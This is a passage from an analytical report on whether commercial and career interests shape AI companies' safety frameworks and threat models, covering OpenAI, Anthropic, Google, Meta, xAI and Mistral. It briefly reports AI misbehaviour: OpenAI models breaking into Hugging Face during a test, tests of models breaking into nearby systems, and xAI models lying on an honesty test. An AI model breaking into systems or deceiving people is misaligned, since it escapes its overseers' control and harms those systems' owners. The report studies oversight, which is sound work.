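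The researchers used o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-stakes uses and problems after release, such as medical and financial advice, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Four percent of the company papers dealt with these subjects, compared with 6 percent of the academic papers.

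This gap is too small to be strong evidence that profit influences what companies study. If the percentages refer to the safety papers, they amount to about 15 company papers and 48 academic papers on the subjects in question. Even if companies and universities were equally interested in these subjects, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in seven. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet 94 percent of the academic papers also did not cover these subjects.

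Profit could still matter if academics follow the companies' lead. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI have more citations than those of the top four universities combined, so its choice of topics probably influences what other researchers study. Academics also depend on the companies for records of how people use chatbots. The comparison can't isolate the effect of profit because the universities aren't independent of the companies.

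The findings on bias are stronger evidence of a difference. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on testing models and making them follow instructions before release, and that only academics still pay attention to research on ethics and bias. Even these findings may exaggerate the difference, because the study's count excludes system cards, where companies often publish the results of bias tests.

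A newer count found even less research on some everyday harms. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on threats to users' minds, such as addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills people no longer practice. It found 10, although more than 2,000 of the papers concerned AI safety. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but this one would have to have missed hundreds for such work to be common in AI safety research.

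The researchers also searched technical documents about seven companies' models from 2022 to 2025. The companies regularly discussed discrimination, offensive content and false answers, but said much less about addiction or lost skills. This comparison is more useful than the one between companies and universities because all of these are deployment harms. Fixing false answers makes the product more attractive, while reducing addiction means getting people to use it less.

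Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several other explanations, including regulation and the difficulty of measuring harm to someone's mind. Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason, since checking whether an answer is true can also take a lot of work, yet false answers get plenty of attention. The pattern fits commercial interest, but false answers may also turn out to be much more common than addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard also say their list of reasons relies heavily on their own perception.

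### Companies that give their models away

If interest shapes threat models, companies that publish open-weight models should play down misuse or stress marginal risk.

Meta's framework only partly fits this expectation. To be included, a danger has to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to repair. A danger is net new if nobody could cause the same harm today with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Like California's law, this marginal risk test doesn't account for what competitors' models can already do. Google also uses a world without generative AI as its baseline when it defines thresholds for misuse, but it considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google mainly sells closed access, yet its framework clearly makes room for the argument that seems most useful to an open-weight company,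 which is that competitors' models already offer the same capabilities. However, Google also publishes some open-weight models, and its framework lets it release a model's parameters if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Meta says open release helps safety because outsiders can inspect the model. It also notes that weapons and cyberattacks could involve either closed or open-weight models. But Meta promises to update its published risk assessment if a model moves from closed to open release, and so concedes that open release can change the risk.

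Meta's last criterion may matter more to its business. It excludes harms that are gradual or partly reparable, and Meta says it handles those through other safety processes. A chatbot that slowly made millions of teenagers dependent on it would probably fall outside the framework. This exclusion suits a social media company, but it would suit a chatbot company that sold only closed access just as well.

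The French company Mistral makes a stronger case for openness. It was responding to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which ranked it last of nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. For the summer edition, its staff surveyed the companies and collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, from published tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

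| | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
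| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the index penalizes open-source work and that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and called open models the check on that power.

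The objection is partly fair. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning, which is extra training that can remove them. A company that lets anyone download its models can hardly score well on it. But most of the other indicators, such as whistleblowing rules and outside testing, don't depend on how a company releases its models. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral had published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey, which probably lowered its grade more than its openness did.

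According to Axios, the institute has itself long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panelists share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that helped bring about California's law. The grades also depend on whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it took part in the institute's survey. A company that considers extinction unlikely will therefore lose points for its opinion as well as its conduct. This can't explain Mistral's last place, though, because six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety.

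Mistral's statement probably shows the closest match between a company's position and the danger it names. Mistral lists concentration of power first and would gain from its proposed remedy, more open-weight models. The closed-model companies leave this risk out of their lists. But the Delphi panel also ranked it among the five most severe risks. Mistral can be right about the danger even if more open-weight models are a poor remedy, since they also make misuse harder to stop.

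### Why the lists look alike

Google and Meta both state that their frameworks deal with severe or catastrophic harm and that other policies cover the rest. A risk's absence from a framework is therefore weak evidence that the company ignores it. But California's duties on safety frameworks don't automatically extend to a company's other safety policies, so a risk handled under those policies may get just as much work but less outside scrutiny.

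The companies also borrow from one another. Google's framework cites material from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. xAI defines harmful manipulation in exactly the words Google used two months earlier, and it uses the same two consecutive sentences as OpenAI to explain how it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Copying a competitor's wording takes little effort and makes it harder for a regulator to single a company out. Because of this borrowing, the five similar lists are not independent judgments.

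Governments have helped spread the same list. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the early company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. Companies then revised their frameworks to comply with those laws and rules. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a separate section on loss of control, which wasn't among the dangers METR had listed for Microsoft two months earlier. Meta added one too, even though it had refused to sign the EU code. Meta still had a legal reason to do so, because California's law also covers models that evade control. New evidence about the models may also have persuaded both companies.

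If interest influenced the first few lists of dangers, others, including companies with different interests, could have ended up with similar lists through copying and legislation. A comparison of today's frameworks would then show little connection between a company's business and the dangers it names. The earliest lists are therefore better evidence about motives than the current ones.

Companies that name the same dangers can still make very different commitments about them. Twelve company frameworks score between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Low scores are expected in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies have evidently been quicker to copy one another's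 lists of dangers than one another's commitments.

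## Do companies change their threat models when the stakes change?

Two companies with different businesses may name the same dangers because one copied the other. Following one company over several years avoids that problem. Its founders and history stay the same while its revenue, rivals and models change, so if it drops a commitment just as keeping it becomes expensive, that is some evidence that its interests influenced the decision.

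The timing of a revision can still mislead us about a company's motives. AI models become more capable as the companies that make them get richer, and staff learn from experience which rules they wrote badly. An honest company may therefore revise its safety framework at about the same time as a self-interested one.

### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. Until then, it had assessed models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example by writing propaganda that could swing an election. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely on other measures, including investigating misuse and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

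OpenAI's stated reason was a new set of criteria. The company now gives a danger its closest attention only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and argued that many of the problems with it need society-wide solutions.

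OpenAI introduced these criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so the criteria can't show that the removal was impartial. OpenAI says it based them partly on Meta's criteria, which also leave out gradual harm.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, pointed to its plans for a social network. OpenAI had earlier said that it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, a limit that could have blocked a very persuasive model. It dropped that limit in the same revision. But it kept its restrictions on political campaigning, even though some customers would presumably have paid well for that use.

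The best rival explanation is that persuasion is hard to test for. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn this, and added that persuasion is a more ambiguous danger than a chemical attack. Chatbots have, for example, persuaded people to question conspiracy theories. In the same revision, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. That change has no obvious commercial benefit, which suggests that OpenAI prefers to focus on dangers it can measure.

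Google did the opposite five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation and said it built on Google's own research. So a company can set a threshold for a risk that is difficult to test, though the difficulty may make the threshold a poor one. Regulation probably mattered as well. In April 2025 a draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation optional, but the version that Google and OpenAI later signed covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators lists it again.

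OpenAI's decision therefore fits both explanations about equally well. The commercial explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had dropped a danger it already knew how to test for.

### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have written clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organizations with safety frameworks referred to this kind of marginal risk, some only by implication.

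| | When the idea first appeared | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, for an "extreme emergency" only | Broadened in October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, in its second framework | Partly removed in September 2025 |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025, in their first frameworks | No earlier version to compare |
| OpenAI | April 2025, in its second framework | Still in the August 2026 version of its rules |

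OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, and the 2025 version was still in force in August 2026. The cluster in February 2025 has an innocent explanation, since companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by about then. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence, because both companies gave themselves more discretion than before.

Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while its rivals don't may lose customers. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to relax safeguards when their rivals lack them, but none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI argue instead that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. They may be right, because if a terrorist can already use a rival's unguarded model, blocking the same questions on another company's model mostly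 hinders biologists doing legitimate work.

To use that argument, a company must show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards won't raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, since they have trouble judging even their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a chatbot that gives bad advice to suicidal people adds to the harm even if a rival's chatbot already does the same.

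Small increases can add up too. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 3 percent, and each company considers 3 percent too little to matter. Together, the ten releases raise the risk by about 34 percent.

OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions would prevent the worst abuses if OpenAI could measure the rival's safeguards accurately. A company concerned only with marginal risk should also be willing to tighten its rules when a competitor has better safeguards. Anthropic added such a promise in 2026, but it applies only if the better safeguards cost about the same.

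### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. But it turned some stricter measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

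Anthropic also changed the list of dangers in its policy. According to GovAI, it added sabotage by AI models and divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyberattacks, without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still took cyberattacks into account after leaving them out of the policy, since it later restricted the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

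A less noticeable change may have mattered more to Anthropic's business. Under the old policy, the company had to make a detailed case for safety once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. It dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic could now get much more research out of its models before reaching a threshold.

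Anthropic gave three reasons for the new policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

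Anthropic also had a lot to lose by keeping the promise. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The self-interested explanation is that Anthropic risked little by promising to pause in 2023, when a pause seemed far away, but risked much more by 2026. Anthropic's own explanation differs mainly in claiming that falling behind would be bad for safety too.

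Some of the criticism is about what Anthropic gained from the promise before dropping it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had earlier insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Assurances like these probably made it easier for people who feared AI to work at Anthropic, or at least to stop criticizing it.

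The old policy released Anthropic from its promise only if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one, but he thinks it was better to admit this early than to break the promise once it applied. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but wants Anthropic held responsible for having made the promise.

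GovAI's researchers had mixed views of the new policy. They disliked it at first, mainly because Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to like it more after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that the public can't use.

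But GovAI noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for safety work, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models, without giving up much. GovAI thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can safely slow down alone. In GovAI's view, whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and whether other companies use it as an excuse.

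### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of company safety policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. In a personal account published on the day of the change, he wrote that he wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, give lawmakers something to copy, and help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He wrote that he had never seen them mainly as a way to make one company stop.

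He says the old policy worked fairly well at first. Preventing users from tricking a model into helping with weapons takes work from many departments that have other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that it helped security. He suspects it drew attention to a few measures for protecting the model's files and away from duller improvements that would stop more kinds of attack.

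Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing the next level of safeguards within two years, and staff generally understood that level to require keeping out hackers backed by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something that would slow the company just as much. Finding that a model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards could therefore badly damage Anthropic. He thought the public would gain little from a pause, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

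This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky felt that pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He expects the new risk reports to be more honest because the company no longer has to stop if a conclusion is alarming.

This pressure could affect even people who read their test results honestly. Suppose a company counts missing a dangerous model as a loss of 100 points. If declaring the model dangerous means adding safeguards, at a loss of 10 points, the company should declare it whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If declaring it means a pause, at a loss of 80 points, the company will wait until the chance is above 80 percent. If a test leads staff to put the chance at 50 percent, the company will declare the model dangerous in the first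 case but not in the second.

Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. A company that counts only half of that harm would need a 20 percent chance before it accepted the cheap safeguards, and it would reject the pause whatever the tests showed. This calculation assumes that staff estimate the danger correctly. The effect is stronger if they read ambiguous results more favorably when a pause is at stake.

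Test results are often ambiguous. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that it is high. Larger studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Karnofsky's admission is partly a statement against interest, because it gives people a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier assurances. But he also used it to argue for releasing the company from an expensive promise. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so he didn't invent the argument at the last minute. His belief that nobody made an unreasonable decision is harder to rely on, since people under pressure may not notice how the pressure affects them.

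His remedy of removing the consequences of a finding makes the finding easier to announce, but it also makes the announcement less useful to anyone who wanted the company to stop. Requiring an outsider to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would have dealt with the pressure and kept the consequences. Anthropic says it is testing outside review, but its policy requires it only when a model is extremely capable and the company has redacted much of the report.

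### Three disputed rulings

Companies also have to decide how their rules apply to particular models. Gallagher describes three decisions that went in the company's favor. She writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that looks for broken safety promises, so her examples are not a random sample.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale, in case the model itself does something harmful. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

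The framework partly supports OpenAI, because it mentions long-range autonomy when it explains why a model with strong hacking skills is dangerous. But the line that requires the safeguards doesn't make that autonomy a condition, and Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the rule was clear. Also, if OpenAI couldn't test for long-range autonomy reliably, it couldn't be confident that the model lacked it. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the kind of behavior these safeguards were supposed to prevent.

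Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and was satisfied with the results.

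Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after that update, with a separate report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading. But if the second answer is true, Google tested the model and failed to publish the results in time, which is a smaller fault than releasing it untested.

xAI had a numerical limit, which leaves less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's defense was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. One score just below the limit could easily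 be chance, but a series of them would suggest that xAI was adjusting its models or its tests to pass.

xAI's ruling looks the least defensible of the three, because the company could have exempted coding models when it wrote the limit a week earlier. In each case, a stricter reading would probably have delayed a product, and the company's staff decided which reading was right.

### Findings that cost the company

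In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons, but sometimes also blocked harmless requests, which annoyed customers. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that even after a randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

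This is a clear case of a company ruling against its own interest when it could have waited for more evidence. But it also fits the idea that companies weigh how much a finding would burden them. Anthropic had these safeguards ready and described the burden they imposed as reasonable. When a later threshold might have required a pause, Anthropic rewrote the policy before any model had reached that threshold.

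OpenAI made similar decisions. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July. By December, it was planning as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The plan had some basis, since its models' score on one hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. A High rating requires safeguards but doesn't stop development.

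On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and later wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that companies avoid expensive findings, because OpenAI could probably have spent several more weeks testing before it said anything. However, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If true, the report would suggest less commitment to safety work.

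The evidence of Astra's hacking ability soon became hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on September 1 and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

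Karnofsky had described pressure to deny capabilities and pressure to approve safeguards. OpenAI resisted the pressure to deny capabilities, but given the quick release, it is unclear whether it resisted the pressure to approve safeguards. It had some evidence that the safeguards worked, from two tests it designed and ran itself. In the first, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests when users tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. The second gave models a chance to break into nearby systems instead of doing their task. The previous model tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

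The release terms also limited what OpenAI could sell. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. But a Critical rating is also evidence to customers that the model is powerful. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative and said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models.

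OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On August 18 it was still promising to do so, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But it had already made its rules stricter after a break-in and alarming test results. New evidence explains those changes better than commercial interest does.

### How the predictions did

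The theory of bureaucratic politics does better at explaining what companies promise than which dangers they name.

| Prediction | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep decisions for themselves | Mostly holds | Anthropic grades its own goals, and companies settled all three disputed rulings themselves |
| Companies favor dangers they can measure | Holds, with an exception | OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable, but Google added manipulation |
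| Threat models change when the stakes change | Holds better for promises than for dangers | Anthropic dropped its pause promise but added sabotage to its list |
| Threat models otherwise change slowly | Mostly fails | Google has published four versions of its framework since 2024 |
| Companies avoid expensive findings | Mixed | Anthropic rewrote its policy before a costly threshold, but OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical |

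The failed prediction is a point in the companies' favor, because AI companies revise their doctrines often, sometimes in a stricter direction, while armies tend to keep theirs until somebody forces a change. Nor have the companies simply retreated from pausing. Karnofsky doubted that this kind of policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, yet OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, after it had stopped promising to pause. Short pauses may be practical in a way that the open-ended pause in Anthropic's old policy was not.

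A different choice of cases could have changed these results. Watchdogs look for companies that break their rules in their own favor, and have little reason to report one that adds a safeguard it didn't need. Companies that make specific promises also get caught more often than companies that make none. Anthropic has supplied much of the evidence against itself, although it got the best grade in the summer's AI Safety Index.

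The findings that went against a company's interest are a biased sample for the opposite reason. The companies announced them, and a finding that a company talked itself out of leaves no public trace. Three disputed rulings and three or four against the company's interest are therefore weak evidence of how often companies resist the pressure. Estimating that would require records of every close decision, including the ones where staff disagreed and the company released the model anyway.

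It would also help to study a company whose stakes fell. Revenue, competition and model capability have mostly risen together since 2023, so any of them could explain a change late in that period. If a company left the frontier and then restored its old promises, commercial pressure would be a much more convincing explanation for why it had dropped them.

California's law should reduce the sampling problem, because large developers must now justify material changes to their frameworks, whether they tighten or loosen them. But the rule may not cover some of the most important changes, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for legal compliance. Gallagher describes Anthropic's as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. If the duty covers only the legal document, a company could rewrite its more ambitious promises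 without having to explain why.

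## Do safety researchers favor the risks their own work can address?

The people who test a company's models and write its risk reports also have career interests. A researcher who has spent five years learning to catch deceptive models gains if deception turns out to be the main danger, but loses if the remedy is to stop building the models. The bureaucratic politics account therefore predicts that safety staff will stress dangers that call for more of their own work and say less about remedies that would shut down their workplace.

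### Choosing problems that fit one's skills

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) raised the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case a better document won't help much. He gave this objection some weight but took the job anyway, partly because he thought he was especially well placed to do it.

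Carlsmith writes instructions, but when he joined he leaned against the view that badly written instructions were the main danger. His skills explain what he works on, just as an eye surgeon doesn't have to believe that blindness is the worst thing that can happen to a patient. Interest would be a better explanation if he came to think that badly written instructions were the main danger because he writes them.

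Most researchers have less freedom than Carlsmith, because somebody has to approve their computing time. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described how this works at the company in a comment on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. He wrote that alignment work gets "a huge boost" if its backers can argue that it will make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. He thought this probably explained why so much alignment research focuses on the latest GPT model rather than on far more powerful future systems. But he said that abstract capabilities research suffers in the same way, so OpenAI isn't singling out safety.

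Researchers can count the many failures of current models and show within months that the number has fallen, which they can't do for models that don't exist yet. Anyone who judges how serious a danger is by the number of papers about it will therefore underrate dangers that are hard to test, even if every researcher chose a topic for good reasons.

### Hiring, promotion and dissent

The forum post is about how a company could take a risk that every one of its employees would reject. According to the post, bankruptcy would be as bad as the end of the world for a company that pursued only money. Such a company would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20 percent of its market share.

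A company could find willing staff by hiring people who underestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and five applicants estimate it at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 percent. Their average estimate is correct. If the company hires only the first two, its staff will sincerely believe the risk is 3.5 percent on average. This could happen without any manager planning it, through a vague preference for people who fit in.

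Employees who see the danger and refuse to do risky work may lose their jobs to people who will do it, so refusing alone changes little. It still delays the company and probably leaves it with less skilled replacements. The post also suggests that a company could split up information so that no team knows enough to recognize the danger.

Gao agreed with some of this. He called selective hiring "very real" and said that many people who fear human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while people there who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues didn't take extinction from AI seriously. But he doubted that splitting up information mattered much, because OpenAI hadn't often done it and, even when it had, he didn't think it determined whether many people were worried.

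Staff at Anthropic seem to think differently from staff at OpenAI. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that the more senior AI developers' employees are, the more concerned they are. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in the stakes, whereas Anthropic's understood them but felt locked in a race. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count. Still, both companies sell closed models, so their business can't explain the difference. It probably reflects who chose to join each company.

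The forum post lists possible mechanisms without estimating how much each one matters. One commenter warned that a believer in the theory could answer any contrary finding by claiming that "the real mechanism is even more indirect". Another asked how many employees who voice a serious disagreement still work on the same team two years later, which would help test the theory. If critics leave no faster than colleagues in similar jobs, the company probably isn't filtering them out.

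### Pay, shares and permission to speak

Holden Karnofsky described the pressure on Anthropic as a whole not to find its models too dangerous. Individual employees also have money at stake. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might list its shares at a valuation approaching $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Anthropic had filed its prospectus by October 27 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if bad news cut the company's value by a tenth. A finding that stops a major release might cause a drop that large, though a single memo raising concerns won't.

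Marks reports that the most senior staff are the least reassuring about AI. They presumably own the most shares, so this counts against the idea that shares decide what people believe. However, senior staff also tend to have joined early, when a company attracted more people who already feared AI.

Carlsmith expected several things to influence his views, including his salary, his shares and being around people who mostly agree with one another. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. Under the publishing rules he agreed on, Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He thought informal pressure could still affect him, which seems right, since the prospect of disappointing a colleague could discourage him from publishing something the rules allow.

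Safety researchers at AI companies may find access to models harder to give up than money. They can't easily study how the strongest unreleased models behave outside the companies that build them. Researchers whose expertise depends on those models have a reason to prefer remedies under which companies keep building them and safety teams keep studying them.

### Asking people with different employers

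Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, sent the same 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. Company respondents agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or people from civil society.

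This is the opposite of what we would expect if employees simply defended their employer's freedom. But many of the statements described work that safety and policy staff do, so agreeing could also serve their own interests. Agreeing was also easy in early 2023, before any company had published a safety framework.

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, but that difference can change the results only so much. If 50 of the 51 respondents supported a practice and all 41 nonrespondents opposed it, about 54 percent of the 92 experts would still support it. But the researchers chose those 92, so we can't infer from their answers what a typical OpenAI engineer thought.

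Other surveys provide less evidence about the influence of employers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Both figures combine company staff with academics, and the Delphi panel's 2025 ranking of risks also averages the whole panel. The AI Impacts survey does show that this level of worry isn't limited to Anthropic employees.

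A better survey would use a random sample of each employer's staff and include questions about several dangers and remedies, and about when each person first held their views. The timing question is needed to distinguish people who changed their minds after joining from people who joined because they already agreed.

### Staff who spoke up in 2026

Company leaders supported the July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the head of the company rather than defying him. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out and that more people signed later. The signers asked nothing of the companies themselves.

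Several prominent signers, including the chief scientist of Meta AI, are in charge of making models more capable and have little to gain from a bigger safety budget. Their signatures are evidence that the worry has spread beyond safety teams, whose jobs depend on it. The number of signatures gives a minimum for how many employees hold this view, but not the share of staff who do.

Coxon resigned in September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he said he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies and that neither was "acting responsibly". Pretraining makes each new model stronger, and a pause would make his skill in it less valuable. His warning therefore went against his own interest in a way that a similar warning from a safety researcher would not.

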